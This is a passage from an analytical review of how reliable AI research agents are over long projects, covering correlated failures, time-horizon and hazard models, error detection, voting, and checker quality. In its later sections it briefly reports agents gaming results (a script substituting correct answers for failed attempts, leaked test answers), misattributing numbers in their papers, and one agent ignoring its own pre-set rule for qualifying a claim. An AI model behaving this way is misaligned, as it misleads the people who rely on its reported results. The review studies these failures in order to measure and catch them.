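The advantage in answering questions nearly disappeared with the stronger models. The specialized scaffold scored about 87% with all three models, so it may have reached the limit of what the test can measure. The advantage in building tables didn't shrink. On the end-to-end projects, Asta Panda's lead over ReAct was about as large with Claude Sonnet 4 as with the weaker GPT-4.1. Bragg and colleagues didn't run Asta Panda with GPT-5, and all these models are now old, so today's best models may need much less help with whole projects.

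## Whether failures are independent

Suppose an agent gets the experiment design right in 80% of its projects and the analysis right in 80%. If the bad designs and bad analyses occur in the same projects, the agent gets both right in 80% of projects. If they never occur together, it gets both right in 60%. The multiplicative model gives 64%, which is correct only if a bad design makes a bad analysis neither more nor less likely. This is the assumption of independence, and the component scores alone are not enough to check it.

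### The range of possible completion rates

If a project has n necessary components with success rates s₁ to sₙ, the full completion rate can't be lower than

1 − [(1 − s₁) + (1 − s₂) + … + (1 − sₙ)]

or zero, if that is negative, and it can't be higher than the lowest of the rates. The lower limit applies when every failure ruins a different project, so that the failure rates add up. The upper limit is the weakest-link model's answer, and it applies when the failures overlap completely. The product always lies between the two limits.

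The range of possible end-to-end success rates can be very wide. On *ARE-bench*, Lin and colleagues also measured how often a model met every checklist item for a given stage. Among the runs that involved each stage, GPT-6.1-Sol did so in 88% for survey, 73% for design, 90% for data and environment, 85% for code, 77% for execution, 86% for analysis and 81% for writing. If a project needed all seven stages at these rates, the agent could finish anywhere from none to 73% of its projects, depending on how much the failures overlapped. The lower limit is zero because the failure rates add up to more than 100%. If failures were independent, the agent would finish just over a quarter. The real figure is unknown because the average *ARE-bench* task involves only about three stages.

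Whether or not failures are independent, the chance of completing a project is the chance of a good design, times the chance of good code given a good design, times the chance of a good analysis given that both are good, and so on. The multiplicative model replaces each conditional chance with the component's overall score. For example, suppose an agent designs well 80% of the time, and codes correctly 90% of the time after a good design but only 60% after a bad one. Its overall coding score is 84%, so the multiplicative model predicts that it will get both right in 67% of projects, when it actually does so in 72%.

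### Testing the product on published scores

If an agent had the same chance p of meeting each item and its misses were independent, it would complete a fraction pⁿ of tasks with n items. The table compares this prediction with the results of Qiushi Engine on AstaBench's hard projects and of the seven models on *ARE-bench*.

| Agent | Item pass rate (%) | Average items per task | Predicted completion rate (%) | Observed completion rate (%) |
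|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiushi Engine | 82 | 12.7 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 93 | 15.6 | 31 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90 | 15.6 | 20 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89 | 15.6 | 17 | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85 | 15.6 | 9 | 38 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87 | 15.6 | 11 | 31 |
| Kimi-K3 | 85 | 15.6 | 8 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80 | 15.6 | 3 | 26 |

The prediction is close for Qiushi Engine, and it also closely matches the number of misses per task. Li and colleagues list how many checklist items the system met in each of the 40 tasks. Given the length of each checklist, independent misses would produce about 3.5 tasks with no misses, 9.2 with one and 11.2 with two. The actual numbers were 4, 8 and 11.

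Even so, the misses probably weren't independent. In the medication task, the agent missed six items at once because two models were unavailable. Some items were also much harder than others. The agent usually built the main method but often left out repeated runs. For a given average success rate, uneven difficulty lowers the completion rate. If items were independent, two with success rates of 100% and 64% would both succeed 64% of the time, compared with 67% for two items at 82% each. This may have roughly cancelled out the effect of dependence. Four completed tasks out of 40 are also compatible with a true completion rate from about 3% to 24%, so moderate dependence could easily go unnoticed.

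On *ARE-bench*, every model completed at least twice as many tasks as the product predicts. GPT-6.1-Sol averaged about 1.1 missed items per run. If these misses had been independent, its failed runs would have averaged about 1.6 misses, but they averaged about 3.4. Most failed runs missed only one or two items, so the other 29 must have missed around six or seven each.

Using the average checklist length makes the prediction somewhat too low, because agents complete short checklists more often, but this can't account for the gap. Even if half of the tasks had five items and half had 26, the prediction for GPT-6.1-Sol would rise only to 41%. The prediction also depends heavily on which model judges the deliveries. When Lin and colleagues had two other models judge the same deliveries on some of the tasks, one passed 88% of the items and the other 82%. With 15.6 items per task, the predicted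 completion rates would be 14% and 5%.

Lin and colleagues' scores for three broad kinds of requirement allow a better test, because each score is the share of runs that met every item of that kind. GPT-6.1-Sol met all the completeness items in 83% of runs, all the correctness items in 71%, and all the items about respecting constraints in 94%. The product of these shares is 55% and the minimum is 71%. The observed completion rate, 66%, lies between the two, and the other six models' rates also lie between their own products and minimums.

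The product of three broad scores came much closer to the observed rate than the product of 16 item scores, because each broad score accounts for the overlap between failures of the same kind. Dividing a project more finely leaves the product unchanged only if failures are independent. If they tend to occur together, a product of seven stage scores should be more accurate than a product of sixty task scores.

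Multiplying component scores from EXP-Bench can't test whether failures are independent, because the implementation score that Kon and colleagues use gives partial credit and so isn't a success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, multiplying the scores for implementation and for programs that run gives 11.6%, a little below the 14.9% of programs that met both requirements, but the product has no clear meaning.

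### Why failures occur together

Failures can occur together because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent passes each item 99% of the time on easy tasks and 81% of the time on hard ones, half the tasks are of each kind, and misses within a task are independent. With ten items per task, it completes 90% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 51% overall. Its average item pass rate is 90%, which would predict only 35%. The extra completions come from mixing the two kinds of task.

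METR's data strongly suggest that an agent's failures on the same task are not independent. METR has each agent attempt the same task several times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a finding from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) that an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Runs that start together might also share a technical fault, such as a server outage. Zhao found no clear sign that runs from the same batch agreed more often than runs from different batches, but this test would usually miss a small effect.

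A second cause is an early fault that spoils later work. If test texts leak into the student's training data, the accuracy figures, the estimate of their uncertainty and the conclusion are all wrong. The agent may then fail four items instead of one, but the leak alone would have made the project fail. The extra failures therefore lower the item pass rate without changing the completion rate.

The third cause is a wrong belief that the agent applies repeatedly. In the CylindFormer repair, the run that wrongly squared a distance in one part of the training objective reused the expression in another, so one mistake failed two checklist items.

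These causes look alike in a table of scores but need different remedies. If tasks differ in difficulty, the evaluator can group similar tasks and multiply the scores within each group. If an early fault is spoiling later work, correcting it should also fix the later steps. If the agent has a wrong belief, correcting one instance may not help, because the agent can repeat the mistake in the next file.

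One failure can also make another less likely. An agent that uses most of a fixed budget on repeated runs may have little left for an ablation, so it often fails at one of the two but rarely at both. A simplified program that doesn't test the research idea may also be easier to run than a correct one. In such cases, the completion rate can be lower than the product of the component scores.

### When dependence helps and when it hurts

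Dependence is good for a chain of steps that must all succeed, because several failures then cost only one project. It is bad for backups, such as a second model that repeats an analysis in case the first gets it wrong. The table shows both cases for two components that each succeed 80% of the time:

| Relationship between the failures | Both must succeed | One success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Never occur together | 0.60 | 1.00 |
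| Independent | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Always occur together | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each row adds up to 1.60, the sum of the two success rates, so dependence raises the chain's success rate by as much as it lowers the backup's. With independent failures, a backup reduces the failure rate from 20% to 4%. A correlation of 0.5 triples that to 12%, and if the failures always occur together, the backup is useless. The backup figures also assume that someone can tell which of the two results is right.

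Versions of a program written by separate teams may not be the independent backups that software engineers once hoped for. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 versions of a missile-defence program that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each version was very reliable, but in a million tests they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, since people working separately can still find the same part of a problem difficult.

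Language models have the same weakness, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected from random wrong answers (%) |
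|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42 | 13 |
| Helm | 60 | 33 |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But more accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, design and size. If this also holds for research, replacing a weak checker with a strong one from another company would catch more errors overall, but the remaining errors would more likely be ones that both models make.

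Random guessing is a low baseline, because writers of multiple-choice questions choose wrong answers that look plausible. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to share errors when they were both right. And a backup's value depends on how often both models fail on the same questions, not on whether they give the same wrong answer. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that two models fail independently just because different companies trained them.

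### Time horizons and half-lives

One can also think of a task as a long series of small steps and ask whether failures are independent over time. METR's time-horizon data are the main evidence on this. METR measures a horizon in four steps, which Nguyen and Fithian describe for its set of 228 software tasks:

1. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few usable times and relied on an expert's figure.
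2. Each agent attempts the tasks several times, and a program decides whether each run succeeded.
3. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the task's length, t.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α describes how able the agent is and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(α/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its odds of success fell from four to one to even over two doublings of length, so they roughly halved with each doubling.

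METR (2026) stresses that a horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work on its own. Horizon estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted. In a later note, METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain why. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a very simple explanation. For every minute of work that a task would take a person, the agent has the same chance of failing. Its success rate then falls exponentially, like the amount of a radioactive material, and its 50% horizon, h, is its half-life:

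p = 2^(−t/h)

This is the multiplicative model applied to time. If a task consists of many equal steps, all necessary and with independent chances of failure, doubling its length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The chance of success is the same whether we treat an hour of work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

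Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The model also predicts that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, which implies that high reliability is possible only on very short tasks.

People's results didn't fit a constant rate of failure. They succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of tasks that took 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant rate would predict 0.4% success. Ord mistakenly gives 6.25%, which makes the gap look much smaller than it is. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the data also mixed people of different ability, and the most able would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

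### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute for an agent that has succeeded so far. Ord's model keeps it constant. Hamilton (2026) used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, in which it can change:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This could mean that an agent or a person who gets past the difficult beginning of a task is likely to finish it.

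Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard in a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because the estimates for every model agreed in direction. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The values for METR's curve are based on the assumption that the odds of success halve each time task length doubles.

| Task length | METR's curve | Constant hazard | Weibull curve with k = 0.6 |
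|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 25% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| Length for 99% success | 36 seconds | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

For a project four times as long as the horizon, the constant hazard predicts a success rate less than a third of what the other two curves predict. METR's curve and the Weibull curve are almost identical at ordinary task lengths, and Hamilton found that each was the better fit for seven of the 14 AI models. The two curves differ greatly at very high success rates, so current data are little help in estimating how long a task an agent could complete 99% of the time.

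However, the apparent fall in the hazard may come entirely from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks of every length are hard. It will complete 50% of the one-hour tasks. It will complete 81% of the easy two-hour tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. The success rate falls by only nine points between one hour and two, as if the second hour were much safer than the first, although the hazard is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

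Zhao proved that if the odds of success fall by less than half with each doubling of task length, METR's curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which is true, however accurate the curve became.

Repeated runs can help, because two runs of the same task share its difficulty. In the example above, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 81% for an easy task and 1% for a hard one, or 41% overall. This equals the chance of completing a single two-hour task, because the hazard is constant within each task. The hazard rises during a task if two runs both succeed more often than one run of double the length, and falls if they both succeed less often. In Zhao's model, two runs of a task of length t are as likely to both succeed as one run of length 2^(1/k) × t, so the comparison gives an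 estimate of k.

Zhao applied this to two versions of METR's data and found no convincing evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five leading models in the older data, the results suggested a rising hazard, even when Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches. Zhao also cites a study by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

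The newer data are less clear. Nine of the ten leading models appeared to have a rising hazard in Zhao's main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. Zhao's method also assumes that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard work as short ones. If longer tasks are harder per minute for AI than for people, the estimate of k could be above 1 even if an agent's hazard never rises during a task.

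Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks was for AI and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes would succeed on 95% of two-minute tasks but only 50% of 30-minute tasks. Moving the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours.

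Experiments that lengthen the same task can separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, leaving them only to carry out a long series of simple steps. Their accuracy on each step fell as the number of steps grew, partly because a model was more likely to make a mistake when its context contained its own earlier mistakes. Larger models also showed this effect of earlier mistakes, but letting a model reason before each answer reduced it. These steps were much simpler than research, where an agent can also stop, test its work and correct it.

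*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a hazard that rises in long runs, with success collapsing in as few as 16 steps when agents directed themselves. But its projections for longer tasks are hard to interpret. It gives an average success rate of 61% per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The 42% is presumably an average over cases with very different success rates, in which the reliable cases account for nearly all the successes on long tasks.

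Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, where each shorter version is the beginning of the next, and running every version many times. For the data-selection project, one version might end when the training program works, the next when all the runs have finished, and the last when the report is complete. The evaluator could also plant an error early in some runs. If agents then failed more often at later steps that didn't use the faulty result, the error would be making them less reliable.

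## Detecting and repairing errors along the way

The multiplicative model gives an agent one attempt at each step. In practice, an agent can often look at what it has just done, find a mistake and try again. Suppose it does a step correctly with probability p, notices a mistake with probability d (the detection rate), and repeats the step until it sees nothing wrong. Let q be the chance that the step ends up correct. The agent either gets the step right at once, or it makes a mistake, notices it and is back where it started, so

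q = p + (1 − p)dq

Solving for q gives

q = p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time and never checks its work completes 12% of its projects correctly. If it notices 80% of its mistakes and retries those steps, with the same 90% chance of success on each attempt, each step ends up correct 97.8% of the time and it completes 64% of its projects correctly. If it notices 95% of its mistakes, it completes 90% of its projects correctly.

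Improving detection helps about as much as improving skill here. Starting from the 64% case, halving the agent's error rate to 5% raises the completion rate to 81%, while halving the share of mistakes it misses raises it to 80%. A mistake spoils the project only if the agent misses it, and the chance of making a mistake and missing it is (1 − p)(1 − d). A mistake the agent notices only requires another attempt. This is the main argument that undetected errors limit long work more than the overall error rate does.

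But real checks also raise false alarms. If the agent rejects a correct step with probability f and does it again, the formula becomes

q = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d))

When f equals d, the check rejects good and bad work equally often, and q falls back to p.

A retry may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt. If the student's agent misunderstands how the dataset marks its test texts, it will probably leak them again. The last row of the table assumes that half of all mistakes recur on every retry.

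| Checking | Each step ends up correct (%) | All 20 steps correct (%) | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 12 | 20 |
| Agent notices 80% of mistakes | 97.8 | 64 | 22 |
| Agent notices 95% of mistakes | 99.4 | 90 | 22 |
| Agent notices 80% of mistakes and rejects 20% of correct work | 97.3 | 58 | 27 |
| Agent notices 95% of mistakes, but half of them recur on every retry | 94.7 | 34 | 40 |

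In this example, recurring mistakes lower the completion rate far more than false alarms do. Even perfect detection would raise the last completion rate only to 36%, because the agent would know that a step was wrong but be unable to fix it. When detection is imperfect, retries can also do harm, because each one gives the same wrong result another chance to pass the check.

How much work an agent has to redo depends on when it notices the mistake. If it finds the leaked test texts before training starts, it loses a few minutes, but if it finds them after all six training runs, it has to repeat all six and may not have the budget. The detection rate should therefore count only the errors that an agent notices before it starts the next step.

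### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula also assumes that a missed mistake leaves the agent just as reliable at later steps, which wasn't true of the non-reasoning models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to every word. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

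To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of a long text, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but they did worse as the share of errors grew.

By contrast, the versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may have protected them. That protection would be harder to get in research, where most steps have to build on earlier results.

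Telling the models to check their work did little to help. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking used up their context window and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Removing old turns from the context worked better, but only because the current total already contained everything the model needed.

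*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to long engineering assignments. It saves the agent's context together with the state of its working environment, so after a mistake the agent can return to an earlier point and keep what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised the success rate with several models and scaffolds. It addresses two of the problems above by removing the damage from the agent's files and giving the agent a reason to try something different.

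### A million steps without an error

With enough checking, even a modest model can complete an enormous number of steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would have practically no chance of completing it unaided.

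Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the new position. The scaffold repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

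1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one vote in a thousand were wrong, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of getting every move right, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step.

Voting works when the model rarely repeats the same mistake, which was the case here. When the model attempted 10,000 positions twice, it never got the same one wrong both times. There were exceptions in the full run, including a move that took 18 rounds to decide. The scaffold also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because those were wrong more often and tended to be wrong on the same moves. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that majority voting barely helped with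 running totals. Their votes all came from a model reading the same long history, which probably explains much of the difference.

Few research steps are like a move in this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and the position of the disks contained everything else the model needed, whereas an analysis may depend on a decision that the agent made days earlier. The votes also had to match exactly, but two sound experiment designs will almost never be identical. Voting also favours the most common answer, even if it is wrong. If an agent designs a good experiment 30% of the time, and its bad designs all make the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes would give it a good design only 7% of the time. Finally, three votes on the result of a training run require at least three training runs.

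Some parts of research fit this approach, such as copying figures from logs into a table. Meyerson and colleagues leave more open-ended steps to future work. They report promising early results from agents that vote on how to divide up a long multiplication, but that problem still has a single right answer.

### How often agents notice and repair their errors

The best data on less artificial work come from agents that operate ordinary software. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while editing documents, filling in spreadsheets or using websites. Without help, the agents corrected 55% of their errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, typically in two or three steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its desktop errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%, so this ability seems to improve as models do.

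If an agent had made at least one error, its chance of completing the task depended on how many it had repaired:

| Errors repaired | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0 |
| Some | 18.0 |
| None | 20.6 |

Repairing only some of the errors was no better than repairing none, as we would expect if a single remaining error is usually enough to spoil a task. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a run with only one error can't be partly repaired. The runs in the middle group therefore had more errors to begin with and were probably attempts at harder tasks. The last row also shows that some errors are harmless.

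Agents do much worse with errors that happened a while ago. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) introduces *CUA-Recovery*, a benchmark in which agents continue from their own failed runs, at various distances from the original mistake and without being warned about it. Kimi-K3 completed 67% of a set of desktop tasks within three tries from a clean start, but noticed only 8–19% of the errors it inherited. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, no agent noticed more than 44%. These rates are lower than those of Duan and colleagues partly because the benchmark uses only failed runs, which leaves out errors that agents find easy to repair.

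Most of the agents that noticed an inherited error still failed. They often left the faulty state as it was or repaired only some of its consequences, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations responded to a flawed design by adding caveats. Undetected errors are therefore only part of what limits long work. The formula treats every detected error as repaired, which was usually false in these tests. A more accurate version would multiply the detection rate by the chance that the agent then repairs the damage.

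Better models won't necessarily notice a larger share of their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a comparison of three models that had to correct their answers without outside help. GPT-3.5, which was right 66% of the time, corrected 27% of its mistakes. The strongest model, which was right 94% of the time, corrected only 17%, probably because a strong model's few mistakes are the hardest to notice. If neither model changed many correct answers to wrong ones, the strongest model still ended up with about 5% wrong, compared with about 25% for GPT-3.5.

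### Errors that produce no error message

A crash is a sign that something is wrong, but an agent gets no such sign when a program runs and calculates the wrong thing. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, studied these silent errors by having four models try to repair each of 50 software bugs five times. GPT-5 produced a repair in all 250 of its runs, but only 44% of the repairs passed the tests. All five of its repairs failed for 19 of the bugs, which account for 68% of its failures.

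For most of those bugs, then, a sixth attempt would probably have failed too. If two-thirds of an agent's mistakes in research recurred like this, even perfect detection would raise the completion rate in the 20-step example only from 12% to 25%. Changing the instructions hardly helped. When Mehta asked GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing the code, its success rate rose from 44% to 46%. Asking it to write a failing test first left the rate at 44%.

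Mehta also measured a kind of false alarm by giving the models reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The models changed the correct code in 60–90% of runs. Because the reports said there was a bug, this rate overstates how often an agent would change correct work unprompted.

Tests catch the silent errors that somebody has anticipated. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of failures in an agent system in daily use. The system's thousands of tests stopped 87% of known failures from recurring but prevented no new ones. A person reading the output was the best detector. The failures that lasted longest lay between simple parts that each worked correctly, so tests of the separate parts would not have found them.

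Research offers many opportunities for such errors. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an agent system searched for smaller sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order. One of its scores was reversed, and every check missed this. The auditing agent had read the score as its designers intended. In another run, the auditor prevented a false discovery by checking a public leaderboard and finding that good solutions to the problem already existed.

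An agent also gets no error message when it skips work. Li and colleagues report that Qiushi Engine entered a repair state 184 times in its 40 AstaBench projects, an average of 4.6 times per project, so it evidently noticed many things that had broken. But it also left out ablations, and those omissions produced no error message.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) found that most unsupported numbers in papers by research agents were real results attributed to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A checker that only tests whether a number occurs somewhere in the agent's files accepts almost all of them. A stricter checker, which traces each number to the result it is supposed to describe, was seldom wrong when it approved a claim. But most of the claims it could not approve were also sound, so an agent that redid them all would waste much of its time.

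### Checks that run the code

The largest test of agents checking research is *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories shared a preprint server, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies were experiments on small language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

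In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. This shows agents can find and admit their mistakes without a person pointing them out. These counts don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many wrong claims went uncorrected.

A journal that one laboratory set up provides better figures. Its referees, which were also agents, read only the text of each paper. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these mentioned the limitation. In the formula, that is a detection rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 63%. For the agent with 20 steps at 90%, such a check would raise the completion rate only from 12% to 17%, and the agent would need about 54 attempts at steps instead of 20. With the same detection rate and no false alarms,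 the completion rate would be 51%. Sixteen drafts are too few for precise rates, but a check that objects to correct work nearly as often as to faulty work is clearly of little use.

Agents that worked with the code did much better. While the referees were unavailable, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that test answers had leaked into it. Removing the leak lowered the accuracy from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the agent withdrew the paper. A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. The major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases and the minor ones in 24 of 120, so running the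 code also helped distinguish serious objections from harmless ones.

However, code can't settle what a result means. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was none. Rerunning those experiments would reproduce the same numbers without correcting the mistake. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries, and one study plotted thousands of refused requests to a model as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Maier adds that many of the agents ran on the same families of models and so had the same blind spots.

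*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a similar case on a smaller scale. A reviewer reran the code behind five drafts by research agents and reproduced all the reported numbers. In one draft, the agent claimed that adding a certain kind of data had improved a model's predictions, but in its own control experiments, scrambled data had changed the predictions just as much. Before seeing the results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim in this situation, but it did not apply the rule. The reviewer found the problem by comparing the abstract with the controls, and the agent rewrote its conclusion to say that it had not established the effect.

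## Research as repeated search rather than a single pass

The multiplicative model describes an agent that goes through a project once. But if attempts take few resources, an agent can make many and keep the best, so even a very unreliable agent may get a good result.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

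1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. An agent that succeeds once in 15 attempts, as GPT-5 did on *ResearchGym*, would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 97% chance in fifty.

This is too optimistic if some tasks are much harder than others. GPT-5 succeeded only once, in three attempts at one of five tasks. If it would succeed at that task a third of the time and never at the other four, then with ten attempts at each it would almost certainly solve only that one. Its average chance of solving a task would be 20%, not 50%.

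### When the checker makes mistakes

The agent also has to identify which attempt succeeded. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones. Of 1,500 attempts by this agent, 100 are good and 1,400 are bad. The checker accepts 90 of the good ones and 140 of the bad ones, so only 39% of the attempts it accepts are good.

In general, if the checker accepts a share t of good attempts and a share f of bad ones, the chance that an accepted attempt is good is

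pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

This is the formula for retrying a single step, applied to whole attempts. It doesn't depend on the number of attempts, k, so more attempts don't make an accepted result more likely to be good. They only make it more likely that the checker accepts something. The table shows how often an agent with p = 1/15 ends up with a good result if it stops at the first attempt the checker accepts.

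| Checker | 10 attempts (%) | 100 attempts (%) | No limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Accepts 90% of good and 1% of bad attempts | 44 | 86 | 87 |
| Accepts 90% of good and 10% of bad attempts | 32 | 39 | 39 |

With the worst of these checkers and ten attempts, the agent delivers a bad result 49% of the time, more often than a good one. Accepting every good attempt would raise the limit on its success rate only from 39% to 42%, whereas accepting 1% of bad attempts instead of 10% would raise it to 87%. This is because the agent can try again after the checker rejects a good attempt, but not after it accepts a bad one.

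*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied this ceiling in programming, where the checker is a set of tests that some faulty programs pass. Weaker models wrote more faulty programs, and their faulty programs were more likely to pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same relationship with more thorough tests for the same problems and on a separate set of programming problems. Measuring f on a stronger model's mistakes therefore makes the formula overestimate how much a weak model gains from repetition.

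When an agent can make many attempts, the quality of the checker that judges them matters more than the agent's average component score. Research therefore divides into work with a trustworthy metric, such as making a program faster, and work without one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* makes the same distinction. It argues that agents can't use hill-climbing, which means repeatedly keeping whatever change improves a score, to reach a good set of hypotheses or to learn when to abandon an approach.

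### How a search agent works

A simple example is Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets an agent improve the training of a language model overnight. The agent repeats five steps:

1. It proposes a change, such as a different learning rate or model architecture.
2. It edits the training program, the only file it may change.
3. It runs the program for exactly five minutes on one graphics chip.
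4. A separate file, which the agent may not edit, measures how well the trained model predicts text it hasn't seen.
5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and continues from the new version. Otherwise it restores the old one.

The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The fixed running time makes the experiments comparable, since a larger model that learns more per step but takes fewer steps gets no unfair advantage.

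Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked together. These changes cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by about 11%, even though Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand. Only one proposal in 35 helped, so the agent might have scored 3% on a component test of its ideas.

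*Autoresearch* follows a single line of versions, while AIDE, an agent from the company Weco, keeps every version in a tree. AIDE writes several separate drafts of a program, runs them and repairs those that crash. It then takes the draft with the best score and makes one measurable change to it. If a branch stops improving, the agent can continue from another.

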